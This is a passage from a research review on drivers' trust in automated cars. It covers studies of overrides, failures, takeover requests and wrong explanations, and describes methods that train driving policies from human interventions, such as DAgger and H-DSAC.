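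The interviews afterwards suggest why trust might not have risen. Drivers gave about ten inputs each, and only 48.7% changed what the car did. Sometimes no change was necessary, because the other vehicle had enough room. In other cases the software ignored the driver's warning, for example because the other vehicle was more than 100 metres away. Nine of the 15 drivers found it annoying or confusing when nothing happened, and eleven said that the car's behaviour after an input was sometimes unclear.

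These complaints fit the research on ignored input, but the interviews also support the idea that correcting the car's errors makes drivers more aware of them. Four drivers felt obliged to give input, which made the car seem less able to cope, and one said, "If I start indicating all the time, it does not feel automated." Wang and colleagues conclude that drivers could take the need for their help as a sign that the car lacked competence. Always acknowledging the driver's warning should increase trust if ignored input is the problem, but would not help much if the problem is the errors themselves.

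Five drivers had the opposite complaint, that the car reacted too abruptly to their input. One wanted to feel they were contributing but thought an immediate lane change was too much. The car's response may therefore need to be proportionate as well as visible.

### How much control people want to keep

Drivers may want control for reasons other than distrust. In *Information vs situation*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) showed 206 licensed drivers still images and short descriptions and asked them to imagine being in an automated car. In one scenario, another car cut in dangerously on a busy motorway and the automated car made an emergency stop. In the other, the automated car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason until a school came into view. At each of three points, participants chose what they would do, and the researchers converted the choices into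 SAE levels, from 0 for taking over the driving to 3 for checking a phone.

The study varied how much information the car displayed and which scenario came first, but not how much control people had, so it can't show whether having control changes trust. People who trusted the car more said they would leave more of the driving to it (a correlation of 0.52). People's trust correlated more strongly between the two scenarios (0.62) than the amount of driving they would leave to the car did (0.34). They said they would leave less to the car on the motorway in every scene, including the first, before anything had gone wrong.

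Participants who saw everything the car was processing trusted it somewhat more than those who saw less in the motorway scenes after the other car cut in, but they did not leave more of the driving to it. A display designed to raise trust could therefore do so without changing how much people supervise the car.

*I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025), an earlier report by the same researchers, includes comments volunteered by fourteen participants. Several viewed the car favourably but still wanted control. One felt safe but preferred to handle the situation personally, and another thought the car was doing its job but "would be happier that I can take over if necessary". Others worried about other drivers, a concern that improving their own car would not remove. Fourteen volunteered comments can't show how common these views are, and people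 may act differently when a car actually cuts in than when they imagine it.

### Vetoes and unused overrides

The remark about being able to take over raises the possibility that control increases trust even if nobody uses it. A veto is one way to offer such control. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), 32 people rode in a simulated car under four conditions. The car gave no explanation of its actions, explained them afterwards, explained them beforehand, or explained them beforehand and let the driver approve or reject them. The car could handle all the driving itself, so safety did not depend on the driver's answer.

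Du and colleagues predicted that drivers would trust the car most when they could veto its actions, because they would be least uncertain about what it would do. They also expected the veto to add to mental workload, since drivers would have to keep making decisions. In their abstract, they link higher trust to explanations given before the car acted, but mention no benefit from the veto. Drivers with a veto also heard the explanation in advance, so any advantage over a car that gave no explanation could come from the explanation alone.

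Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022) write in *EMMI*, a description of a German research project on trust in automated driving, that users who can override automation generally trust it more, even if they never do so. The description contains no data on this. For the claim about unused overrides, it cites a single conference paper, Schaefer and Straub's *Will passengers trust driverless vehicles?* (2016), on removing the steering wheel and pedals. It gives no sample size or effect size with the citation, which is therefore weak support for a general rule about overrides.

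The claim is plausible, but it doesn't specify what people are trusting. A passenger with a stop button is less vulnerable to the vehicle's actions, and may feel more at ease about the ride without thinking any better of the car's decisions. A questionnaire that asks only how much people trust the vehicle would not separate ease about the ride from trust in the car's decisions.

The extra trust is justified only if the person could use the override in time. Oetermann and colleagues warn that taking over is mentally demanding for someone who has not been following the road, and can endanger traffic. If a passenger relaxes because of a brake pedal they would reach too late, the override has raised trust without adding safety. The project therefore proposes indirect guidance, in which the person states a wish and the automation carries it out.

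### Adjusting how the car drives

Adjusting driving style is a form of indirect guidance that concerns preferences more than errors. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. The researchers, most of whom work at Porsche, studied a cruise control that uses map data to choose a speed for each part of the route while the driver steers. Drivers often override it, and an earlier study of the same system on real roads found that they did so mostly to suit their own taste, for instance in a particular bend, and not because of traffic.

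In the production version, the car forgets these adjustments and the driver must repeat them on the next trip. The experimental version uses them to change its planned speeds. It doesn't simply copy the driver, because people tend to react late and then overdo the correction. The software first moves the start of the driver's action back along the road. If the driver pressed the accelerator from distance *d*₀ to distance *d*ₙ, the new starting point is

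*d*₀ − 0.5 × (*d*ₙ − *d*₀)

with a limit of three seconds' driving. A press between the 100-metre and 140-metre marks would thus count from the 80-metre mark. The software then averages the driver's speed with the planned one and smooths the result. If the plan was 50 km/h and the driver went at 60, the car will do about 55 on the next trip. If the driver presses again to reach 60, it will do about 57.5 on the one after that.

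Schwager and colleagues tested an adaptive driving system in a simulator with 43 regular users of driver assistance, recruited internally. Drivers were significantly more satisfied with the adaptive version and intervened significantly less often. Unlike the systems in the photograph and text experiments, this one actually changed in response to feedback, and drivers gave feedback only when they wanted to.

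The researchers set out to test satisfaction and the frequency of interventions, not trust. Fewer interventions may mean only that the car was already driving at the speed people wanted. Satisfaction also doesn't make the car more trustworthy. The standard version slows to reach each lower speed limit exactly at the sign. In an example from the earlier road study, a driver pressed the accelerator four times as the car slowed for two successive limits, and explained that it should have slowed later and more smoothly. A car that slows later and more gently will pass the sign above the limit.

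Other work on personalisation is less direct. *Designing The Drive* (2025), a review of in-car interfaces, summarises a simulator study that compared manual driving with a standard and a personalised automated style. It gives average comfort ratings of 4.6 for the standard style and 5 for the personalised one, with no difference between the two in the analysis. In the survey for *What's Happening* (2025), 17 of 30 people agreed that personalised settings would increase their trust and satisfaction, but they were mainly thinking of how the car communicates, such as visual alerts for someone with a hearing impairment. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports higher trust after researchers optimised a car's displays over several sessions, but that result also concerns what the car shows people rather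 than how it drives.

### Stop signs and following distances

Under the proposal by Honeycutt and colleagues, a correction's effect on trust would depend on whether the driver is fixing an objective error or expressing a preference. If a car fails to slow for a stop sign and the driver has to brake, trust should fall because the car made an objective error. If the car follows others at a gap of 1.5 seconds and the driver sets it to 2 seconds, the driver is expressing a preference. Trust should then stay the same, or perhaps rise as the car comes to drive more as the driver would.

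This remains a hypothesis for driving, because none of the driving studies above compared the two kinds of correction. The Honda study involved predictions that soon turn out right or wrong, and found no significant change in trust. The Porsche study involved preferences and found greater satisfaction. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they come from different cars, tasks and questionnaires.

The two kinds of correction are also harder to tell apart on the road than in a laboratory. A gap of 1.5 seconds may be a matter of taste, but at 130 km/h a gap of half a second is only 18 metres, which is dangerous whatever the driver prefers. A driver who lengthens the gap may not know whether the car was following closely by design or had misjudged the distance. Software that adapts to drivers faces the same uncertainty. Schwager and colleagues note that it should learn only from voluntary adjustments,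 so it would first have to separate them from necessary ones. They skipped this step because the system was designed to handle every situation on their simulated route.

Participants in the photograph experiments saw the same number of errors whether or not they corrected them, so worse performance can't explain the lower trust in 2020. But a driver who has to brake because the car missed a stop sign has also learned something important about the car, and ought to trust it less at the next one. To isolate the effect of correcting, an experiment would need a second group who see the same failure without having to act, for instance because a safety system stops the car. If both groups lost the same amount of trust, the failure would explain the loss. Only a greater loss among the drivers who braked would show that correcting a car lowers trust in it, as correcting seemed to do in the photograph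 experiments.

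## Simulator and test-track experiments on failures, takeovers and explanations

Simulators are well suited to measuring how much a failure alone lowers trust, because the car can fail in the same way and at the same point for every driver. If trust then drops, researchers know what caused the drop and when it happened. But trust means accepting a risk, and drivers in a simulator risk little because they cannot get hurt. Researchers try to make up for this with small penalties. Kraus et al., for instance, told participants that an accident would reset their Tetris score to zero.

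### Two swerves in a fifteen-minute drive

Ebinger and colleagues had 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving complete three drives on the same 33 km of simulated motorway. The car had conditional automation, and drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet. The researchers told drivers that they remained responsible for safety but did not tell them about the system's limits. On the third drive, the car swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Half the drivers experienced this early, after roughly 4 and 9 km, and the others late, after roughly 22 and 27 km. Drivers rated their trust eight times per drive, including 10 and 90 seconds after each failure.

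Trust ratings fell immediately after the failure, by an average of 31% in the early group and 35% in the late group. Ebinger and colleagues had expected early failures to reduce trust more, because drivers who have used a system for longer should understand it better. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.63), but with 20 drivers in each, the 95% confidence interval ranges from a late drop 12 percentage points smaller than the early one to a late drop 19 points larger. The late failure also came only about eight minutes further into the drive than the early one, and all the drivers had already completed two drives. The experiment therefore can't show whether a failure in the first week of ownership reduces trust more than one after a year.

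Ebinger and colleagues analysed how trust recovered among the 20 drivers in the early group, who had about ten minutes of faultless driving after the second swerve. Their trust was already rising 10 seconds after that swerve ended and kept rising until the sixth of the eight ratings. Time of rating accounted for about a third of the variation in trust (generalised eta squared 0.33), and the researchers conclude that trust recovered fully.

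The drivers' gaze seems to have recovered faster than their stated trust. They watched the road more when the failure began and went back to their videos just as quickly when it ended. By the end of the drive, they watched the road no more than they had at the start. Ebinger and colleagues caution, however, that the data can't show whether attention and trust really recover at different speeds. They also suggest that the tablet should pause the video automatically, because drivers had to pause it by hand before or after reacting to the swerve.

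### High risk or worse driving

The first two drives compared low and high risk. In the low-risk drive, the weather was sunny and the car drove reliably. In the high-risk drive, it rained heavily, visibility was poor, and the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told drivers that half their payment depended on how this drive went, though they later paid everyone in full.

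| | Low risk | High risk | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.78 |
| Takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.13 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% | 0.72 |

All participants did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues point out that trust usually grows with use, so this order should have hidden the effect of risk rather than produced it. They conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk, and relying less on a drifting car in heavy rain seems sensible.

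It is less clear whether the drivers were responding to risk itself. A car that drifts towards the lane marking is driving worse, which would be a reason to trust it less even on a dry day. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025) varied driving errors and information about risk separately. Its 70 participants watched recorded drives with and without errors, some after a briefing that made automated vehicles seem either dangerous or safe. The car's errors predicted trust, but the briefings did not. This suggests that the drifting accounts for a good part of the drop from 5.72 to 3.77, though the rain may also have mattered, since hearing about danger is much weaker than driving through a storm.

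### Takeover requests and malfunctions

In both experiments the car performed badly without warning. A car may also detect that it has reached a limit of its design, such as the end of the motorway, and prompt the driver to take over. Kraus et al. distinguish such limits from malfunctions, which are sudden errors in conditions the car should be able to handle.

In the first experiment, 31 people recruited at Ulm University played Tetris in a simulator while the car drove itself and overtook slower traffic. Everyone received two takeover requests, and about half also experienced a mild malfunction, in which the car gave a signal, slowed and stopped at the roadside. A second experiment, with 47 people, left out the takeover requests. About half the participants learned beforehand that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, can confuse the sensors and trigger a safe stop,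 and they went through one such stop in practice. The table shows average trust on a scale of 1 to 7 for people who experienced each event.

| Event | Before | Just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Second takeover request | 5.86 | 5.47 | 5.27 |
| Malfunction, first experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, no explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
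| Malfunction, second experiment, explained beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust recovered after the first takeover request and after the malfunctions, but not after the second request. Kraus et al. leave open whether repeated requests do lasting damage. The study's design could also explain the lack of recovery. The last rating came from a seven-item questionnaire instead of the usual five-item one, and the experiment ended there, so trust had no further chance to recover. Participants also filled in the longer questionnaire just after the malfunction, and at that point trust fell from 5.33 to 5.22 even among people whose car had worked perfectly. The change of questionnaire would therefore explain little of the 0.63-point drop after the malfunction, but it weakens the evidence on second requests.

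The explanation appears to have prevented the drop in trust. But the two malfunction groups had only 11 and 12 people, and each was tested separately, so the difference between them could be partly chance. The explained group had also practised a safe stop, so either the explanation or the practice might have helped. In the first experiment, everyone had practised a malfunction without hearing the reason for it, and their trust dropped anyway, so practice alone is probably not enough. The warning about the glare did not lower trust much before the drive. People who had heard it gave an average rating of 5.19, against 5.33 for the others, which is not a significant difference.

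When a car requests a takeover, the driver learns that the car has a limit and that it can detect that limit in time. A driver who had assumed that the car could drive anywhere should trust it less after the first request, but one who already knew that it handled only motorways has no reason to trust it less and could fairly trust it a little more. Drivers who take over by choice, as those in the simulated rainstorm did about three times each, don't find out whether the car would have requested a takeover.

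A driver who takes over unasked may distrust the car's driving, while one who takes over on request shows some trust in the request. Counting both kinds together can therefore misrepresent trust. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, an on-board assistant issued the takeover requests, so more takeovers indicated more trust. When the assistant gave information only on demand, drivers complied less often if 67% of it was accurate than if all of it was. When it offered its reasons unprompted, accuracy did not affect compliance. Stated trust did not change in either case.

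### Failures on the screen

Drivers may also take over because of a fault that doesn't affect how the car drives. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) recruited 38 people, 37 of whom completed the study, to do word-search puzzles in a simulated car with conditional automation. In one drive, the screens failed to show the turn signals while the car was overtaking, and nothing alerted the driver to this "silent" failure. In the "explicit" failure drive, a ransom note for £200 in Bitcoin, addressed to the participant by name, appeared on the screen at the same point. A third drive had no failure. The car overtook properly in all three and never requested a takeover.

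Six drivers took over after the silent failure, nine after the ransom note and none in the drive without a failure. The difference between six and nine was not significant, and trust questionnaires gave similar results for all three drives. Drivers who took over reported less trust than those who left the automation on, but they may have trusted the car less from the start.

Payre and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trust, judged by behaviour, fell after the failures. The evidence for the silent failure is weak, because only one of the six drivers who took over reported noticing the missing signals. It is hard to say why the other five took over, since the car drove the same way in the drive when nobody took over. The ransom note had a clearer effect, with 24 drivers going back to their puzzles afterwards, compared with 32 after the silent failure. Payre and colleagues interpret this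 as a loss of trust, but the note also gave drivers something else to look at, and the researchers themselves suspect that some were busy with the screen.

In this experiment, the danger came from the takeover. Drivers who took over steered less steadily than the automation, and one crashed four seconds after seeing the ransom note and taking control, although the car had been driving properly.

The opposite holds when a silent failure affects the steering. In the simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a car with partial automation heads for a motorcycle without warning in every automated drive, and hits it unless the driver intervenes. The driver needs to notice the motorcycle. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), another simulator study of silent driving failures, offers some support for this. Its statistical models suggest the displays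 it tested affected takeovers indirectly, through drivers' awareness of the situation. If so, a display could help drivers take over in time without first lowering their trust in the car.

### Drivers who leave an evasive manoeuvre alone

A driver can also interrupt a car while it is avoiding a crash. *Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023) examined how often this happens, using a real car on a test track in Virginia. The 36 participants, aged 30 to 75, had first spent about two hours on public roads switching between manual driving, partial automation and conditional automation. An experimenter in the back seat was actually steering. On the track, the car followed another vehicle at 45 mph until a cardboard box came into view. About 78 metres before the box, the car either braked to a stop or swerved around it, with a moderate force of about 0.3 g.

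Of the 34 participants with usable video, only two intervened, one in each kind of manoeuvre. Eleven, including those two, reached for the steering wheel or the brake. Britten and colleagues infer that most people trusted the system enough not to intervene. They did not ask participants about trust, and base this inference on earlier studies in which drivers who trusted automation more took over later or less often.

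Surprise and lack of time could also explain the inaction. Twelve of the 34 drivers were looking away from the road when the manoeuvre began. The two who intervened braked after 2.3 and 3.0 seconds, and the swerve lasted only about five seconds, so a slower driver might have missed the chance. But the braking manoeuvre lasted nearly eight seconds and just as few drivers interrupted it, so lack of time is a poor explanation for inaction in that case.

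A more serious difficulty is that the researchers had told participants that the experimenter in the back seat had a second set of controls and could take over if necessary. Participants who counted on this backup could sit still without trusting the automation. Britten and colleagues accept that the experimenters' presence may have influenced the result. The car's own behaviour may have mattered too, because by the time drivers understood what was happening, they could feel the car slowing or moving aside and had little left to correct. Not intervening at that point takes less trust than reading a book earlier in the drive.

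Two out of 34 is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 20%. In simulator studies that Britten and colleagues cite, between 16% and 26% of drivers intervened when the car braked hard for a vehicle cutting in, and over half did so when an automated car performed a manoeuvre meant to bring it to a safe state. Britten and colleagues attribute the difference to their gentler manoeuvres. The setting may also contribute, since drivers do not always behave the same way in a simulator as on a road. In one study Britten and colleagues cite, drivers responded to takeover requests faster in real traffic.

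Doing nothing was the right choice on the Virginia track, because the car avoided the box by itself. But Britten and colleagues also describe experiments with partial automation in which some drivers watched the road with their hands on the wheel, did nothing, and hit an object that the car failed to avoid. Because the same inaction can be right or wrong depending on the car's ability, researchers can learn little about calibration from it unless they know what the driver had reason to expect of the car.

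### Wrong explanations for good driving

Drivers' expectations come partly from the car's explanations of its own driving. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens when these explanations are wrong. They showed 232 people short simulated videos of a self-driving car in situations such as a pedestrian crossing in fog or a tyre going flat at speed. A voice and a dashboard display explained what the car was doing and why. Each participant watched nine scenes three times, with only the explanation changing between viewings.

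- Accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- Wrong reason: the car brakes for the pedestrian, but the explanation mentions a cyclist.
- Wrong action and reason: the explanation announces a merge to the right because of a cyclist, while the car is in fact braking for the pedestrian.

After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on it in that situation or take control themselves.

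| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

All these differences were significant (p < 0.001). The last row is surprising because people had watched the same driving. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when the announced action would have caused a crash.

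The drop looks like poor calibration because the driving was faultless throughout, but Kaufman and colleagues allow that people may be right to connect the explanations with the driving. A car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have misidentified the pedestrian, and such a mistake could affect its driving next time. If the explanation reflects what the driving software has detected, an error in it is evidence about the driving. But if a separate program composes the explanation afterwards, the error may show only that this program is unreliable. Participants could not tell which was the case.

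The design probably accounts for part of the effect's size, since anyone who sees the same clip three times with different explanations will notice that they are meant to judge the explanation. The participants, many of them students, watched clips of 10 to 30 seconds and had nothing at stake. Their general trust in automated vehicles was no lower at the end than at the beginning, although they felt they understood the vehicles' decisions less well. Wrong explanations therefore seem to have affected how people judged each clip more than their attitude to automated vehicles. Every clip had an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong one is worse than none.

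Kaufman and colleagues warn that a driver with conditional automation who loses trust because of a wrong explanation may take over at a bad moment, as the driver who saw the ransom note did. Drivers may also trust the car too much. Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a paper on cars that talk with their drivers, that plausible wording can change people's confidence without making the car more competent. Feng adds that a successful conversation after a driving failure could make people accept the car again before its driving has improved.

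### Full recovery: calibration or forgetting

Ebinger and colleagues found that trust recovered without any conversation, and it also recovered in the experiments by Kraus et al. Whether it should have depends partly on what went wrong. In the experiments by Kraus et al., the car detected its own fault and stopped safely, as a driver would want, so a quick recovery of trust is easy to defend. In the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, the car strayed into the next lane without warning, and nobody told the drivers why or whether it would happen again.

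This is arguably good calibration, because the car did drive well again and drivers were rating their trust "at the moment". Ebinger and colleagues regard the steady adjustment as a sign of high temporal specificity in Lee and See's sense.

The weakness of this argument is that the drivers had so little evidence. After the second swerve they saw about 23 km of faultless motorway driving. If swerves happen at random, a car that swerves once every 50 km on average will complete such a stretch without a fault 63% of the time, and few people would knowingly watch videos in a car that swerved that often. The drivers couldn't tell from ten faultless minutes that the problem had gone, and they had just seen it twice within 6 km.

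"Forgetting" may not be the right word either. Drivers may start out expecting automation to work almost flawlessly, which Kraus et al. call a "perfect automation schema", and drift back to that expectation once nothing contradicts it, while still remembering the failure. Their initial trust can't have rested on much experience of this version of the system, because they had covered only 4 km of that drive at the first swerve and the researchers had told them that each drive used a different version. Their gaze also fits this reading. They looked at the road no more at the end than at the start, whereas drivers who had learned to be careful might have trusted the car again and still looked up more often.

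Walker and colleagues treat malfunctions and recovery from them as a fundamental part of the experience people use to calibrate their trust. A one- or two-hour session can't show how much of that experience lasts. Over months of use, a driver may go thousands of kilometres between failures, and their attention can slip in the meantime.

Feng proposes judging repaired trust by people's later choices about the ability that failed, as well as by their immediate reactions. Kraus et al.'s glare explanation would make a good test because it gives a cause that drivers can anticipate. A driver who had learned from it would look up from the game when a large white truck came alongside, and otherwise keep playing. A general trust rating could return to its old level whether or not the driver did this.

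## Training driving policies from human interventions

The failures in the simulator experiments were scripted, so taking over did not prevent later ones. When researchers train a driving policy on takeovers, each takeover can change how the car drives afterward. Whether it drives better depends on what the training method infers from the takeover and whether the person was right to step in.

### Why copying drivers fails

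The simplest way to train a driving policy is behaviour cloning, which records people driving and fits the policy to predict what they did in each situation. It fails because the policy's small errors take the car into situations that the recordings don't contain. Drivers who expect a truck to merge usually open a gap early, so their recordings hold few examples of what to do when the truck is already halfway into the lane. A policy that brakes slightly late ends up in that situation and, trained on few examples of it, is likely to make another error.

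*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how mistakes can compound when a policy imitates an expert. If the policy chooses wrongly with probability ε per step in the situations the expert encountered, its expected number of mistakes over a drive of *T* steps can be as high as *T*²ε, because one early mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. If mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, the expected number would be *T*ε. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100 (ten seconds at ten decisions a second), the two figures are 10 and 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the larger figure but only doubles the smaller. The larger figure is a worst case, and a policy that can return to familiar situations will do much better.

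DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, limits how quickly a driving policy's mistakes accumulate. The policy drives, and an expert states what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The policy then trains on these new examples together with all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to the length of the drive, provided the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake.

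### Supervisors who take the wheel

DAgger is awkward for human experts. While the policy has full control, the expert turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. Ross and colleagues also let the expert control the car at randomly chosen moments, but control then switches back and forth and the steering seems to lag. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people respond by changing how they steer, such as by overcorrecting, and that the policy then learns the distorted steering.

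In Kelly and colleagues' human-gated version of DAgger, the expert watches the policy drive, takes over when they see danger, and keeps control until the car is safe again. Only these recoveries become training examples. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres, in simulation and in a real car among simulated obstacles. All the policies started from 10,000 recorded actions and received up to 10,000 more over five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated version left the road and collided less often than DAgger or behaviour cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had spoiled the expert's corrections.

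They also warn that their method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly spot danger and react to it. That seems to exclude a driver who is watching a film while using conditional automation.

Human-gated DAgger learns from what the expert did, but not from the mistake the policy was about to make. Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) learns from both the interventions and the human's driving. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, also limited how far the policy could rely on the human, so that it had to learn to avoid takeovers. HACO trained more safely than the methods they compared it with. But supervisors usually rescued the car by slowing it down, and the finished policy adopted this as its normal way of driving, so it drove slowly and often gave way at intersections.

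Proxy value propagation followed in 2023. It gives the human's action a high value and the overridden action a low one, then spreads these values to situations where nobody intervened. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended it into H-DSAC (Human-Guided Distributional Soft Actor-Critic).

### How H-DSAC learns from an override

H-DSAC trains two neural networks. The critic estimates the value of each possible action in a situation, and the policy chooses the action.

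1. At each step the policy proposes an action *a*ₙ. If the supervisor intervenes, the car carries out the human's action *a*ₕ instead. The executed action is *I* × *a*ₕ + (1 − *I*) × *a*ₙ, where *I* is 1 during an intervention and 0 otherwise, so the car never blends the two.
2. The software stores each step in one of two buffers. The novice buffer holds the steps that the policy drove. The human buffer holds those that the supervisor drove, along with the action that the policy had proposed.
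3. The critic learns to give the human's action a value of +1 and the overridden action a value of −1. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single number, and the wider the standard deviation, the less each label moves the mean.
4. Using both buffers, the critic also learns to match the value of each action to the value of what the policy would do next, multiplied by a discount γ. The method has no reward for speed, comfort or progress.
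5. The policy shifts towards actions to which the critic gives high values.

The last two steps include an entropy term, a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied so that the policy goes on exploring. The full target in step 4 is

γ × [*Z*(*s*′, *a*′) − α log π(*a*′ | *s*′)]

where *Z* is a value drawn from the critic's estimate for the next situation *s*′ and the next action *a*′, π is the policy, and α sets the size of the bonus. The policy update maximises *Q*(*s*, *a*) − α log π(*a* | *s*), where *Q* is the critic's mean. (In the printed formula for learning from overridden actions, a 1 stands where the label −1 belongs, apparently a misprint.)

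If the car is holding its speed beside the merging truck and the supervisor brakes, braking in that state gets +1 and holding speed gets −1. With no entropy term, a discount of 0.99, and a policy that would still hold its speed in that state, the value one step earlier is −0.99. Ten steps before the override, which is one second at ten steps a second, the value is −1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.90. A hundred steps before the override, it has shrunk to about −0.37.

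These inherited values change as the policy improves. Once the policy brakes beside the truck as the supervisor did, the value at that point becomes +1, and the state ten steps earlier inherits +0.90. If the policy brakes half the time, the positive and negative values cancel out and the earlier state inherits zero. The low value also helps only if the critic assigns a higher value to another action a second earlier, such as easing off the accelerator.

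The labels don't record how much an override mattered. Holding speed gets −1 when the supervisor takes over to prevent a crash, and so does waiting behind a stopped bus when the supervisor is merely impatient.

### Results in simulation and on a campus

Li and colleagues trained their policies on 20 scenarios in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and tested them without a supervisor on 10 others. In the table, success means reaching the destination.

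| Method | Total steps | Human-controlled steps | Success | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 50,000 | 50,000 | 97% | 0.39 |
| Behaviour cloning | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0% | 0.12 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 50,000 | 34,900 | 30% | 2.10 |
| Proxy value propagation | 50,000 | 15,700 | 80% | 0.65 |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 83% | 0.31 |
| DSAC, with no human | 1,000,000 | 0 | 77% | 0.47 |

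Behaviour cloning never reached the destination, although it had as much human driving data to learn from as any other method. Its low crash count is weak evidence of safe driving, because a car that covers little distance has few chances to crash.

The clearest benefit of a human supervisor was safer training. DSAC, which uses the same kind of learning but with a hand-written reward and no human, had about 7,440 collisions during training, compared with 32 for H-DSAC. DSAC also drove twenty times as many steps, but its collision rate was still higher, at about 7.4 per thousand steps compared with 0.6 for H-DSAC.

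The advantage over proxy value propagation is less certain. Li and colleagues trained each method only three times, with different random seeds. Success varied by ±5 percentage points for H-DSAC and ±3 for proxy value propagation. If these are standard deviations, the 3-point difference in success has a standard error of about 3.4, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in crashes is more convincing, at nearly five times its standard error, but the ten test scenarios cover only a narrow range of the situations a car might meet.

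Li and colleagues then trained a small driverless vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians and cyclists. Training lasted 100,000 steps at 10 Hz, which works out to 2.8 hours, although they reported about two hours. At first the vehicle moved almost at random and the supervisor took over often. Takeovers became less frequent up to about 40,000 steps, increased at around 50,000 when there was more traffic, and then decreased again. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete the training route by itself. It later handled a route it had not trained on, which included a busy intersection.

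Two or three hours is a short time to learn this on real roads. But Li and colleagues do not report how many test runs they made, how many succeeded, or how another method performed on the same routes. The vehicle's task was also easier than that of a camera-based policy, because separate software had already found the obstacles and reduced them to 240 distance readings.

### Correcting a policy built on a language model

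Human interventions can also correct a policy that can already drive. In *Learning from Human Driving*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a small network to LMDrive, a policy built on a large language model. The network learns from human interventions in the CARLA simulator to predict what a person would do and how likely they would be to take over. The car then drives with a weighted average, *P* × the human-like action + (1 − *P*) × LMDrive's action, where *P* is the predicted probability of a takeover. If one action steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, their average may steer straight at it. H-DSAC's switch avoids this risk.

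| Routes | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 27.0 → 35.6 | 47% → 55% | 0.724 → 0.650 |
| Short | 50.4 → 64.0 | 61% → 73% | 0.745 → 0.856 |
| Very short | 52.1 → 72.6 | 65% → 80% | 0.787 → 0.920 |

Shi and colleagues write in their abstract that violations fell as driving improved, but on long routes their infraction score, which is higher when there are fewer violations, got worse. The car also got further on those routes, so it may have broken more rules in total without breaking more per kilometre. The gain on short routes is also uncertain, because the paper gives the starting score as 0.745 in one table and 0.845 in another.

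With at most 1,500 frames of human intervention, the policy had a lower driving score than the uncorrected policy on both short and long routes. On long routes, it scored 26.5, compared with 27.0 for the uncorrected policy. Shi and colleagues suggest that the network had seen too few takeovers to predict when one was needed. All the experiments took place in simulation, with people intervening by keyboard.

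### Learning from preferences

An intervention can also serve as a comparison, in which the human's action was better than the policy's in the same situation. Preference learning, widely used to train language models, needs only such pairs. A common version minimises

−log σ(β log π(*a*⁺ | *s*) − β log π(*a*⁻ | *s*))

where *a*⁺ is the preferred action, *a*⁻ the rejected one, β a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, the main design choice is how to build the pairs, and the method works only as well as they reflect what people really prefer.

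Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, get several preference pairs from one takeover by assuming that the supervisor would prefer the same correction at each of the next few points on the car's predicted path. Their software draws the path the car would follow over the next second, and the supervisor takes over if that path leads to trouble. After 10,000 steps of training with human supervisors in MetaDrive, the method reached a 76% success rate, against 46% for proxy value propagation and 11% for HACO. Supervisors drove for 2,900 steps with this method, 4,900 with proxy value propagation and 6,300 with HACO.

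These figures don't show whether the method is better than H-DSAC, because neither study tested the other's method. Proxy value propagation scored 80% in the H-DSAC study after five times as many steps, so some of its disadvantage here may come from slower learning rather than a lower maximum score.

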